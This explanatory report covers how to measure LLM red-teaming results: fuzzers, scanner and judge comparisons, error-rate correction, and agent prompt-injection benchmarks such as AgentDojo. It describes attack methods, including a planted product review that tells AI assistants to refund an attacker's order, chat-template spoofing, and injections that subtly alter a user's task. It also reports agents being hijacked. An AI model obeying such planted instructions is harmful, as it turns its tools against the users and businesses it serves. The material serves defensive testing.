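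The highest reported success rate comes from *REPRO* (2026), an evolutionary search that succeeded on every request in three public collections against 36 models, with a median of 24 queries per request. Its developers warn that the judge also steered the search, which ran until the judge recorded a success. Such a search will eventually reach 100% even if the judge has a small rate of false alarms. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of refusals as successes, it has about a 95% chance of recording at least one false success in 300 refusals.

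In the broadest test of recent commercial models, which didn't involve fuzzing, Conley and Chang (2026, *Proprietary Problems*) sent 30,090 single messages and 6,986 multi-turn attacks to 15 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to Cisco, where they work, the single messages succeeded 2% to 65% of the time, depending on the model, and the multi-turn attacks 8% to 88%. The models also ranked differently on the two kinds of attack, so a team choosing a model from single-message results could pick the wrong one.

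*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that defences that looked robust against fixed attacks have failed against adaptive ones, such as those in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

These results can't tell the shop what success rate to expect against a model released in late 2026, because fuzzing research still relies heavily on old models. TemplateFuzz's developers, for example, ran their detailed tests in 2026 on Llama 2, which came out in 2023.

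### New kinds of attack and whole applications

Yu and colleagues admit that GPTFuzzer struggles to find new attack patterns and that its templates often share the same expressions and structures. This is expected, since the method starts with human-written templates and keeps whatever works. Wei and colleagues count 12 of their 47 findings as novel, but they measure novelty by distance from known prompts, so a known attack in very different wording could count as novel.

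TemplateFuzz varies the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks who wrote each part of a conversation, and leaves the harmful question unchanged. Shen and colleagues imitated this formatting inside ordinary messages and report success rates of 80% to 100% on five commercial models. The idea for this new kind of attack came from the researchers, who chose what to vary and wrote the rules for varying it, and the fuzzer then found the variations that worked.

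The experiments also provide little evidence about failures of whole applications. The best evidence comes from PromptFuzz. Yu and colleagues adapted six of its prompts to ask for an application's system prompt and typed them by hand into 20 popular applications. The most successful prompt worked on 13. However, they did not run the fuzzer against these applications, and revealing a system prompt is a much smaller failure than paying a refund that isn't due.

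Unit 42 argues that keeping an application within its intended purpose may be harder than blocking harmful requests, because an out-of-scope request may not look harmful. A polite request for a refund after 90 days is one example.

Some newer fuzzers attack simulated applications. *AgentVigil* (2025) varies instructions planted in material an agent reads. *VeriGrey* (2026) also uses the sequence of tools the agent calls as feedback. For example, if a planted instruction gets a shop's assistant to look up an order for the first time, that could count as progress even if the assistant doesn't issue the refund the attacker wants.

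## The hands-on comparison of four scanners

Brokman and colleagues ran four complete scanners, garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval, against the same four models. Experiments on fuzzing compare ways of producing attacks, but this study also covered each tool's judge, the component that decides whether an attack succeeded. The researchers work at Fujitsu, which makes none of the four scanners, so they had no tool of their own to promote.

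### How the researchers ran the test

Brokman and colleagues started with 15 candidates and chose four for their well-researched attacks, frequent updates and active communities. They left out 11, including Promptfoo, promptmap and LLMFuzzer, and acknowledge that others using a similar process might pick a different group.

They used the versions available in the second half of 2024. The targets were Command R from Cohere, Llama 3 8B from Meta, Mistral Small from Mistral and GPT-4o from OpenAI. Because each tool sorts its attacks differently, the researchers regrouped them. Besides jailbreaks and PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, they used three categories:

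- Context and continuation attacks are a mixed group. Some give the model the start of an offensive sentence to finish, and others try to get stereotypes, false statements or private information.
- Gradient-based attacks add strings of text that an automated search, guided by a model's internal calculations, has found to weaken refusals.
- Code generation attacks try to get malicious or insecure code.

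For some attacks, Giskard and PyRIT provided only instructions, so the researchers built those attacks themselves. Giskard also recorded only the attacks that its judge counted as successful. The researchers changed its code to save the others too, so that they could find any successes the judge had missed.

The researchers then labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand: 350 for garak, 260 for CyberSecEval and 165 for PyRIT, which leaves about 270 for Giskard. They excluded replies without a clear outcome. This makes the labels more reliable but probably makes the judges look more accurate than they are, because unclear replies are the hardest to judge. They published the labelled set, which they call preliminary, so that others can test judges on it.

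### The success rates and their margins

The table gives each model's attack success rate, rounded to whole numbers. The margin of error reflects how often the tool's judge disagreed with the hand labels, and the last column shows the range of that margin across the four models.

| Tool and attacks | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o | Margin of error as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
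| garak: jailbreaks | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% | 10.7–17.2% |
| garak: gradient-based | 41 | 48% | 36% | 51% | 50% | 0.05–0.2% |
| garak: context and continuation | 2,852 | 23% | 21% | 25% | 11% | 13.2–26.4% |
| garak: code generation | 252 | 74% | 46% | 82% | 65% | 14.5–18.3% |
| PyRIT: jailbreaks | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% | 0.01–15.8% |
| PyRIT: multi-turn | 20 | 31% | 9% | 19% | 45% | 0.1–22.7% |
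| Giskard: jailbreaks | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% | 3.1–12.6% |
| Giskard: context and continuation | 100 | 40% | 20% | 16% | 26% | 0.2–15.6% |
| CyberSecEval: jailbreaks | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% | 10.7–14.3% |
| CyberSecEval: code generation | 757 | 10% | 14% | 14% | 20% | 18.1–19.8% |

Some of these margins are larger than the success rates themselves. garak's context and continuation attacks succeeded 23% of the time against Command R, with a margin of 26.4%. If the judge was wrong about 26.4% of the replies, the true success rate could be from about 3% to 49%, depending on how many of its mistakes were false alarms rather than missed attacks.

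Other margins are suspiciously small. Nine of the 40 in the full table are 0.2% or less, and the next smallest is 3.1%. PyRIT's margin for jailbreaks against Command R is 0.01%, but the researchers labelled only 120 of PyRIT's jailbreak attempts, and one wrong verdict in 120 is 0.8%. The nine figures are most likely proportions with a percent sign added by mistake, so that 0.12% means 12%. They would then range from 1% to 20%, much like the rest.

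The labelled attacks also don't always match the category they represent. For garak's gradient-based attacks, the researchers labelled prompts from a probe designed to elicit strings that antivirus software and spam filters recognise. For its code generation category, some of the labelled prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, which is designed to elicit abusive text. These margins are therefore better treated as estimates for the probes the researchers labelled.

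### How the judges went wrong

The main finding is that the judges in all four tools made mistakes. For one attack, the judge misclassified 37% of the successful prompts, the worst figure in the study. If the shop ran that attack and 100 attempts worked, its report would show only 63 of them.

In one example, a model accepted a role with no rules and said it would write unethical content. A word-matching judge treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal and recorded that the model had resisted. Another judge missed a successful role-play because it required a colon after the character's name.

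Language-model judges made stranger mistakes. In one multi-turn attack, the model being tested gave two answers to a question about hiding one's tracks online, first refusing and then explaining how to do it. The judge detected the information in the second answer but labeled the whole reply safe because it contained a refusal.

Giskard's judge made the opposite mistake when the model correctly refused to help hack a school's computer. The judge recorded a failure because the refusal didn't offer the user a way to report problems. Giskard had generated that requirement itself, although the assistant was described as working without outside mechanisms.

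PyRIT and Giskard prompt their judge models to explain each verdict, so the researchers could trace these mistakes. CyberSecEval gave no reason when it passed code written to hide an attacker's control servers, so the cause of that error remains unclear.

The table is only weak evidence that model-based judges are more accurate than word matching, because each kind of judge assessed different replies and the gap depends on how some figures are read. Using the printed margins and leaving out CyberSecEval, whose judges include a code scanner, model-based judges have an average margin of 8.4% and word-matching ones 11.4%. If the nine tiny figures are really proportions, the averages become 12.9% and 13.7%, and most of the advantage disappears.

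*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same Fujitsu group, provides better evidence. In it, both kinds of judge assessed the same replies from garak 0.13.2. In the attack categories where the two often disagreed, the model-based judge matched the verdicts of a separate model, used as the reference, 89% of the time, compared with 72% for garak's own judges.

### Why a higher success rate doesn't mean a better tool

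Against GPT-4o, garak's jailbreaks succeeded 55% of the time and Giskard's 8%. The two tools sent different prompts, so these rates don't measure their relative quality. A tool that sent only its strongest jailbreak might reach 90% and find just one weakness. If its developers added 100 weaker attacks, its success rate would fall, even though it would find at least as many weaknesses.

Ranking the tools by number of successes gives yet another order. In the context and continuation category, Giskard had a higher success rate against GPT-4o than garak (26% versus 11%), but garak had about 314 successes to Giskard's 26 because it ran 2,852 prompts and Giskard ran 100. Neither the rate nor the count measures how many different weaknesses a tool found, which is what the shop would want to know.

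In code generation, the tools tested for different kinds of failure. Garak counts a success when the model agrees to write malware, while CyberSecEval often counts one when the model only writes ordinary code with a security hole. GPT-4o's 65% in one and 20% in the other can therefore both be accurate.

PyRIT's multi-turn test is too small to support strong conclusions. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded in nine of 20 conversations (45%), so the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 68%. Even the low end of that range is well above the 9% for PyRIT's single messages. But against Llama 3 8B the two rates were almost equal, and against Mistral Small single messages succeeded more often. Brokman and colleagues say that multi-turn attacks had a higher success rate, but their figures clearly support this for only two of the four models.

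Comparing models within one tool is safer, because each model faces the same attacks, or at least attacks made in the same way. Llama 3 8B had the lowest jailbreak rate with three of the tools and the second lowest with Giskard, so its resistance doesn't seem to depend much on the choice of tool. Command R had the highest rate with garak, Giskard and CyberSecEval, but PyRIT's jailbreaks worked on it only 8% of the time. A team that used only PyRIT might have chosen Command R without learning how easily the other tools could jailbreak it.

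The main tests used bare models, but one side experiment was a little closer to testing an application. The researchers used garak to send context and continuation attacks to GPT-3.5 with different levels of protection from NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's set of filters and rules for chatbots. The unprotected model resisted 76.1% of the attacks. It resisted 81.2% with protective instructions, 92.6% with rules for refusing unwanted topics, and 95.4% with checks on inputs and outputs. The rise from 76% to 81% is small compared with the judge's margins of error in this category, but the full rise from 76% to 95% probably reflects a real improvement.

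All four tools have changed a lot since 2024, so the study's success rates are out of date. Its warning about judges is less dated, because Erez and colleagues still found widespread disagreement in a garak release from more than a year later.

### A later test of Promptfoo and DeepTeam

No later study seems to have run these four scanners on the same target. The closest is Orq's *Three Red-Teaming Frameworks, One Judge Panel, 5,624 Attacks*, which compares Promptfoo and DeepTeam with Orq's own tool, Evaluatorq. Its targets used much newer models (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Medium).

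Orq attacked each model directly and in two simulated agents, one with a minimal system prompt and one with a hardened prompt that specified what to refuse. It limited the comparison to five risks that all three tools cover, including prompt injection and disclosure of sensitive information. Each tool generated its own attacks, with GPT-5.4-mini as the attacker model.

The judging is the most useful part of the design. Orq kept each tool's own verdicts and also had a panel of three other models judge every attack by majority vote. On identical attacks, the tools' own judges reported between 0.86 and 2.47 times as many successes as the panel. DeepTeam ranked first according to its own judge but last according to the panel. The panel was unanimous in 83% of cases, though a unanimous verdict can still be wrong.

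By the panel's verdicts, the success rates against the two agents were:

| Tool | Minimal system prompt | Hardened system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluatorq | 47.3% | 14.9% |
| Promptfoo | 28.7% | 8.4% |
| DeepTeam | 22.0% | 4.6% |

Orq's own tool leads in both columns, but the company says there is no clear winner, which seems right. Promptfoo and DeepTeam swap ranks when their settings change. With a wide range of techniques for each risk, Promptfoo succeeded 16.0% of the time and DeepTeam 8.0%. When Orq instead ran five of each tool's strongest multi-turn techniques, DeepTeam rose to 15.8% and Promptfoo fell to 13.9%. DeepTeam gained mainly by dropping weak attacks such as encoded text.

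The rates for DeepTeam may also be too low. A content filter on the attacker model blocked many of its attacks before they reached the target, and Orq doesn't know why this happened so much more often with DeepTeam. GPT-5 Mini looked safer than the other two models, but Orq warns against trusting that result because the attacker was a closely related model, and its own safety training may have kept it from writing attacks that would have worked.

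A technique's best result could also be misleading. GOAT, run through Promptfoo, had the highest success rate in the test, 80% against the agent with a minimal prompt, but it succeeded only 5% of the time against the agent with a hardened prompt. A team that had already written careful instructions would learn little from the 80% figure.

Orq also estimated that the type of target accounted for 39% of the variation it could attribute to the four factors it examined, and the choice of tool for 17%. The target's share is partly a result of the study's design, because Orq deliberately made one agent easy to attack. Still, rewriting the system prompt cut the attack success rate by 68% to 79%, depending on the tool. A team with a vague system prompt would therefore probably gain more from improving it than from choosing a different tool.

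For a shop that pays refunds, the biggest gap is that the simulated agents had no working tools. Their system prompts described tools, but an attack could at most get the agent to write text that looked like a tool call. Promptfoo's access-control tests therefore had no real records or permissions to attack.

A better-controlled test would fix more conditions in advance. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) does this for individual attack methods. It reproduces 30 published attacks and compares each one's success rate with the rate reported in its original paper. It then runs all of them against ten models, using one set of harmful requests and GPT-4o as the only judge. Using one set of requests would be harder with whole tools, because it would remove the tailored attacks that are the main reason to use Promptfoo or PyRIT. A fair test could instead give every tool the same application, description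 and limit on queries, and have people check a sample of the verdicts.

### Comparisons by features

Most other comparisons list features. *Promptfoo vs Garak*, by Promptfoo's co-founder Ian Webster, lists Promptfoo as best for custom applications and agents and garak as best for "vulnerability scanning". The tools do differ in their use of tailored and prepared attacks, but the table contains no test results. Giskard (2026) argues that buyers can learn almost nothing from feature lists about whether a tool will find the vulnerabilities that matter in their application. Giskard sells a competing product, but Orq's results support its point, since three tools with similar lists of risks had very different success rates.

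*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares ten frameworks, including PyRIT, DeepTeam and its own framework, also called OpenRT. Its table covers the number of attack methods, the types of input, and whether attacks can run over several turns or use several cooperating agents. It also covers whether each framework can run many attacks at once and how easy it is to configure and extend.

OpenRT is rated best or joint best in every column. It has 37 attack methods, compared with 19 for DeepTeam and 9 for PyRIT, and is the only framework with the top rating for configuration. Its own developers assigned these ratings, and the choice of columns favours what they set out to build. garak, Promptfoo and Giskard are not included. Promptfoo would probably have shared the top configuration rating, which Wang and colleagues give to frameworks that users can set up through a configuration file.

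The count of methods includes only attacks from peer-reviewed papers and treats variants of an attack as one. This keeps near-copies from inflating a framework's total, but it also excludes much of what a shop would use, such as a test of whether the assistant pays refunds after 30 days. PyRIT's converters don't count either, unless they come from a published attack. The table also lists PyRIT as text-only, although some of its converters put a prompt into a picture.

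## How far a reported success rate can be trusted

If a scan of the shop's assistant reports an attack success rate of 9%, the true rate could be 2% or even zero, because judges sometimes count a failed attack as a success. They also miss real successes, as many as 37% of them for one attack in the four-scanner comparison. The reported rate also depends on how many times the tool tried each attack and what it counted as a success.

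### Four kinds of judge

Many word-matching judges search for typical refusal phrases and count any reply without one as a successful attack. If the shop's assistant refuses a late refund request by writing that the order is outside the return window, the judge may find no refusal phrase and record a success. If the assistant writes "sorry" and then pays the refund, the judge may record a refusal. Word matching is much more dependable when a successful attack must produce an exact string, such as an invented customer's order number.

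A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and tends to go wrong on replies that don't resemble them. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four safety classifiers on 100 replies, half of them harmful. The HarmBench project's classifier missed 12% of the harmful replies. When a model rewrote the same replies as stories, the classifier missed 36%, although a human labeller judged the stories exactly as harmful as the originals. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four, missed only 2% at first, but it missed every harmful reply once the researchers put harmless answers before and after the harmful text.

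A language model with a rubric reads the exchange along with written rules for what counts as a success. This is the easiest way to check replies against the shop's own policies, but the model may not follow the rules. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from their own. A judge like that might fail to flag a friendly message granting a refund after 90 days, because nothing in the message looks dangerous.

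The last kind of judge checks an attack's actual effect, for example by looking for a refund in the payment records of a test system. Inspect, the evaluation software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets users write judges that examine the closed-off environment where a test ran. Such a check can still be wrong. It might miss a refund paid as store credit, or count a refund caused by another test as a success for the attack. If the payment system is down, every attack fails and the assistant looks safe.

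No single kind of judge is best for every attack. In the test by Erez and colleagues, garak's own judges and the model-based judge disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of 25 attack categories. On prompts that ask the target to support a false claim, garak's judge matched the reference verdicts only 2% of the time, compared with 94% for the model-based judge. But garak's judges did better in four categories, including attempts to extract text from the training data (88% versus 79%). Using the model-based judge only where it improved accuracy most raised overall accuracy from 72% to 88.6% and added $1.66 to the cost of a scan. Replacing all of garak's judges raised accuracy to 89.3% and cost $5.25.

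### An early test of five judges

A judge has two error rates, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show either. Yu and colleagues measured both rates for five judges in their 2023 work on GPTFuzzer, using 1,540 ChatGPT replies they had labelled by hand.

| Judge | Successful attacks caught | Failed attacks wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 34% | 9% | 71% |
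| OpenAI's moderation service | 13% | 3% | 68% |
| ChatGPT | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 8% | 92% |
| Trained classifier | 94% | 3% | 96% |

The accuracy figures imply that about 35% of the replies were real jailbreaks. A judge that never flagged anything would have been right about 65% of the time. The moderation service was barely more accurate than that, and it missed seven in eight jailbreaks. Microsoft also warns in its PyRIT documentation that accuracy can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other. Yu and colleagues suggest that the moderation service missed so many jailbreaks because a reply can give criminal advice without using toxic words.

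The classifier had an advantage in this test because its training replies came from the same model and jailbreak templates as the test replies. It would probably make more errors on the shop's assistant.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 2% of attacks on the shop's assistant really work, and the judges make mistakes at the rates Yu and colleagues measured. The table shows the expected results of a scan with 1,000 replies.

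| | Word matching | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 20 | 20 |
| Successes caught | about 7 | about 19 |
| Failed attacks wrongly flagged | about 87 | about 27 |
| Reported success rate | about 9% | about 4.5% |
| Share of alarms that are real | about 7% | about 41% |

With either judge, most reported successes are false, because only 20 of the 1,000 attacks succeeded and the judge can misjudge any of the other 980. If the developer fixed every real weakness, the success rate that word matching reports would fall only from 9.3% to 8.8%, and the developer could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the fix had done nothing.

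Word matching understates the success rate when attacks often work. At a true rate of 35%, it would report only about 18%, because it misses more successes than it raises false alarms. The two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true rate of about 12%, and below that word matching overstates the rate. A poor judge therefore makes strong and weak applications look more alike than they are.

The same arithmetic affects published scores for judges. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* ranks detectors by F1, which combines recall (the share of successes caught) with precision (the share of alarms that are real). Precision, and therefore F1, depends on how common successes are. On a test set where half the replies were successes, the trained classifier would have an F1 of 0.96, which garak would rate "excellent". With the same error rates in the scan above, it would score 0.58, which garak would rate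 "moderate".

### Correcting the rate

If the developer knows both error rates, the true rate can be estimated:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly flags as successes, and the true-positive rate is the share of successful attacks it catches. For the classifier, the formula gives (4.5 − 2.7) / (94.1 − 2.7), or about 2%, which is the success rate assumed at the start. Rogan and Gladen published the formula for medical testing in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

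The correction needs good estimates of the error rates, especially when successes are rare. Suppose the developer labels 100 failed attacks by hand and finds that the judge wrongly flagged three. The judge's long-run false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. If the reported rate is 4.5%, the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 4%. At the upper end of the false-positive range, the formula gives a negative number, which the developer should read as zero.

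It also works badly with weak judges. The denominator is 0.91 for the classifier but only 0.25 for word matching, so with word matching any error in the numerator is multiplied by about four. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the judge catches 90% of one outcome and wrongly flags 30% of the other. With a reported rate of 30%, they needed about 200 hand labels to narrow the range for the true rate to 10 percentage points, even with unlimited replies for the model to judge.

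A subtler mistake is to measure a judge's error rates on one application and use them to correct the results for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied judges marking two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's true-positive rate exceeded its false-positive rate by 38 points on the first model's answers but by only 9 points on the second's. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident result in favour of the worse one.

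The formula also assumes that the tool reports a rate per reply. If the tool instead counts a request as a success when any one of several tries succeeds, more tries make a false success more likely, as can happen in *REPRO*'s search. With the classifier's false-positive rate of 2.7% and independent mistakes, 50 tries per request would produce at least one false success for about 75% of requests to an assistant that never fails.

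*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that a judge's false alarms can distort reported success rates. It uses 6,642 human labels for replies from four open models under attack. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after correcting for false alarms. Four trained judges also did little better than chance. This second result may not apply to replies in general, because the sample contained only those that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most obvious refusals, and these are easy to judge. On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong, so agreement between judges does not guarantee accuracy.

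### Chance and repeated tries

Even with a perfect judge, an attack that works 2% of the time has only about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries (1 − 0.98^50), so more than a third of such tests would miss it.

If a test of n attack attempts finds no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the rate at which such a result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. This upper limit is about 6% after 50 attempts and 2% after 150. It is higher if the judge misses successful attacks. With a judge that catches only half of them, 150 attempts with none flagged leave a limit of about 4%.

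These calculations require independent tries, and sending 100 prompts five times each isn't the same as sending 500 different prompts. Suppose the average success rate is 2%. Each of 100 attacks might work 2% of the time, or two might always work and the other 98 never. Trying each attack once gives about two successes in either case. After ten tries of each, about 18 attacks will have succeeded at least once in the first case, but still only two in the second.

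*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) measured this spread by sending each of 384 attacks 50 times. Many attacks hardly ever worked, while a smaller group worked much more often. GPT-4o served as attacker, target and judge, so the rates may not apply elsewhere, but a developer can use the same method to find which attacks a stranger could easily repeat. Every repeat uses a query that could have tested a new attack, so it probably makes sense for the shop to try many attacks a few times and then repeat only the ones that worked or came close.

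Repeated attempts can also make an attack look more effective than it is. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) took 160 requests from an earlier study of jailbreaks and sent each one unchanged to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with the model's randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, and many had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

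### What counts as a success

A judge can apply its rule perfectly and still give a misleading success rate if the rule is too lenient. In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) scored the same conversations by two standards. The lenient standard required a reply to meet at least one of three conditions: a complete answer, real values instead of placeholders, or enough detail to act on. The strict standard required all three. Across three runs of 42 attacks on six models, the success rate was 97.6% to 100% by the lenient standard and 66.7% to 78.6% (28 to 33 successes out of 42) by the strict one. The settings were the same in every run, so the strict range also shows how much the results of a small test can vary by chance.

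The shop's assistant might promise a late refund, send a request to the refund tool, or actually trigger a payment. A broken promise may still annoy a customer or create a legal problem, so a lenient count that includes promises is useful. But the shop should count promises and payments separately, because only payments directly cost it money.

The success rate also depends on which requests are tested. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the 160 "harmful" requests in the earlier study weren't clearly harmful. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A model gets a worse security score for giving a sensible answer to a request that isn't clearly harmful.

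### When two rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, success rates can be compared fairly only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and the tests measure those quantities accurately.

In one comparison that fails the first condition, a method called Generation Exploitation had a success rate of 89% against Llama 2 13B, and an older attack, GCG, had 31%. Generation Exploitation's score used the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while GCG's used a single reply. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the gap shows little about which method is better.

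The second condition can fail even when the same judge scores both systems. In a worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge correctly labels about 80% of each system's replies. But it misses more successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second, so it reports success rates of 46% and 60%. Correcting each rate with the judge's error rates for that system gives 50% for both.

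Success rates from different tools usually fail both conditions, as garak's and Giskard's did in the four-scanner comparison. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* says that differences in prompts, number of attempts and success criteria between research papers can change the rate by 50 percentage points or more.

Comparing two runs of one tool on one application is much more reliable, but the judge's error rates can still change between runs. If the shop rewrites its system prompt and the assistant starts to refuse in a warmer tone, a word-matching judge may no longer recognise the refusals. The reported success rate may then rise even though the assistant has become safer.

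### Checking a scan by hand

The developer can find out how far to trust a particular scan in an afternoon or two of reading. In the example below, the judge flagged 45 of a scan's 1,000 replies.

1. Write down what counts as a success before reading any replies. For the refund rule, this might be a payment in the test records for an order more than 30 days old.
2. Label all 45 flagged replies and a random 200 of the other 955, without looking at the judge's verdicts. The sample should cover many different prompts, because replies to the same prompt are often alike. A second person should label some of the same replies, since disagreement between the two usually means that the rule is unclear.
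3. Measure the judge. Suppose 19 of the flagged replies are real successes and none of the 200 others are. The judge raised 26 false alarms among roughly 970 failed attacks, a false-positive rate of about 2.7%. By the 3/n rule, up to 1.5% of the unflagged replies could still be successes, which is about 14 of the 955. The judge therefore caught somewhere between 58% and 100% of the successes.
4. If that range is too wide, add more known successes. One way is to remove the refund rule from a test copy of the assistant, attack it and label the replies, although the judge may make different mistakes on them. PyRIT can do the scoring. According to PyRIT's *Scorer Evaluations*, the user supplies a file of replies, objectives and human scores, and PyRIT calculates the judge's accuracy, precision and recall. Microsoft (2026) files the results under an identifier built from the judge's settings,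 so a team can tell whether it has already measured a particular configuration.
5. Now read the report. The scan contained between 19 and about 33 successes, so the success rate was 1.9% to 3.3% rather than the 4.5% that the tool printed. The 19 confirmed successes matter more than either figure, because the developer can repeat each one, find out which rule failed and test the fix. For later scans of the same assistant, the developer can use the correction formula with these error rates, but should measure the judge again after changing the judge, the attacks or the way the assistant writes.

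## Tests of agents, tools and retrieved documents

An attacker can get a refund from the shop's assistant without opening the chat, by putting hostile text where the assistant will read it. The customer who triggers the attack may be honest, and the assistant's reply to that customer may be polite and accurate. To test for this, a developer has to plant similar text and check what the assistant did as well as what it wrote.

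### From a planted review to a refund

An indirect injection might go like this:

1. The attacker posts a review of a kettle. Most of it is ordinary, but one passage tells AI assistants to refund the attacker's own three-month-old order.
2. A week later, another customer asks whether the kettle is noisy. The application searches the reviews and sends the best matches to the model, including the planted one.
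3. The model writes a request to use the refund function, with the attacker's order number filled in. As Promptfoo explains, only the application's code can act on this request.
4. The shop's code either checks the request, for example by looking up the age of the order, or simply pays.
5. The model tells the customer that the kettle is quiet.

A tool that only exchanges chat messages can send the question in step 2 and read the answer in step 5. It can't plant the review or detect the refund request or the payment, so it would record a pass.

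One workaround is to paste the review into the chat and ask for a summary. This tests whether the model obeys instructions inside quoted text. But the application may handle a customer's message differently from a search result, and the shop's search might never have found the review.

The test should also record steps 3 and 4 separately. If the model requests the refund and the shop's code blocks it, the model has failed but the shop has lost nothing.

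### AgentDojo's simulated workplaces

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a public test environment for this kind of attack. It simulates a Slack workspace, a travel agency, an online bank, and an office with email, a calendar and files. The agent's tools read and change invented data, so a payment changes the balance of a simulated account.

Each AgentDojo test combines a user task, such as paying a bill, with an injected goal, such as sending money to the attacker. AgentDojo places the attacker's instructions in something the agent will read during the user task. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injected goals, which made 629 tests when paired within each workplace. *SecOPD* (2026) describes a version with 949 tests, and all the extra ones are in the office.

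Ordinary code checks the simulated data afterwards to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. AgentDojo can also give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). If the agent can't do it even then, a failed attack isn't evidence that the agent resisted the injection.

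AgentDojo reports three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of tests in which it still completes the user's task.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of tests in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

The last two can overlap, because an agent can pay the user's bill and the attacker as well.

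The usefulness scores matter because an agent that does nothing would pass every security test. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard cut the success rate of a standard attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%.

An attack success rate of zero can be misleading even without a filter. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under AgentDojo's default instructions. In the records, the agent often put off financial actions when the request lacked details, so the researchers told it that it had enough information to act.

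In the original 2024 tests, the standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when it addressed the model and the user by name. With the wrong model name, the rate was 23.7%. The best defence made the agent choose its tools before reading any outside data, which cut the success rate to 7.5%. In the kettle example, the assistant would have no reason to choose the refund tool. But if a customer asks for a refund, the assistant needs that tool, and an injection could misuse it. In 17% of AgentDojo's tests, the tools for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack.

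### New attacks and repeated tries

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests based on AgentDojo. The tests used attacks on an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking.

AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from the American and British institutes then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the office tasks to develop them and others to test them. Their best attack succeeded 81% of the time, so a team that ran only the existing attacks would have badly underestimated the risk. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, although the red teamers had not written them for those settings.

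CAISI also tested repeated attacks with five injected goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% on one try to 80% over 25 tries. If every attack had an independent 57% chance on each try, nearly all would have worked at least once in 25, so some probably had very little chance of working even with repeated tries.

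The average also doesn't reflect how serious each successful attack is. One frequent success, running a malicious program on the user's computer, was also dangerous. Similarly, in the shop, a leaked order history and an unwanted discount code shouldn't count equally.

### Results on newer models

The standard AgentDojo attacks rarely work on recent models. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked in *On Task, Off Track* whether this was because the attackers' goals were too obvious. A model scheduling a payment may easily ignore an unrelated request to change the user's password. They wrote injections that ask for a small change to the user's own task. In one example, the user wants a recurring payment of 50, and the injection asks for 51.

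The table shows the share of AgentDojo test positions at which at least one of three attempts worked.

| Model | Unrelated goal | Harmful change to the task | Incorrect change to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 5.7% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 8.3% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 12.8% | 27.6% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 5.2% | 21.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 8.3% | 16.4% |
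| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 4.1% | 10.9% |
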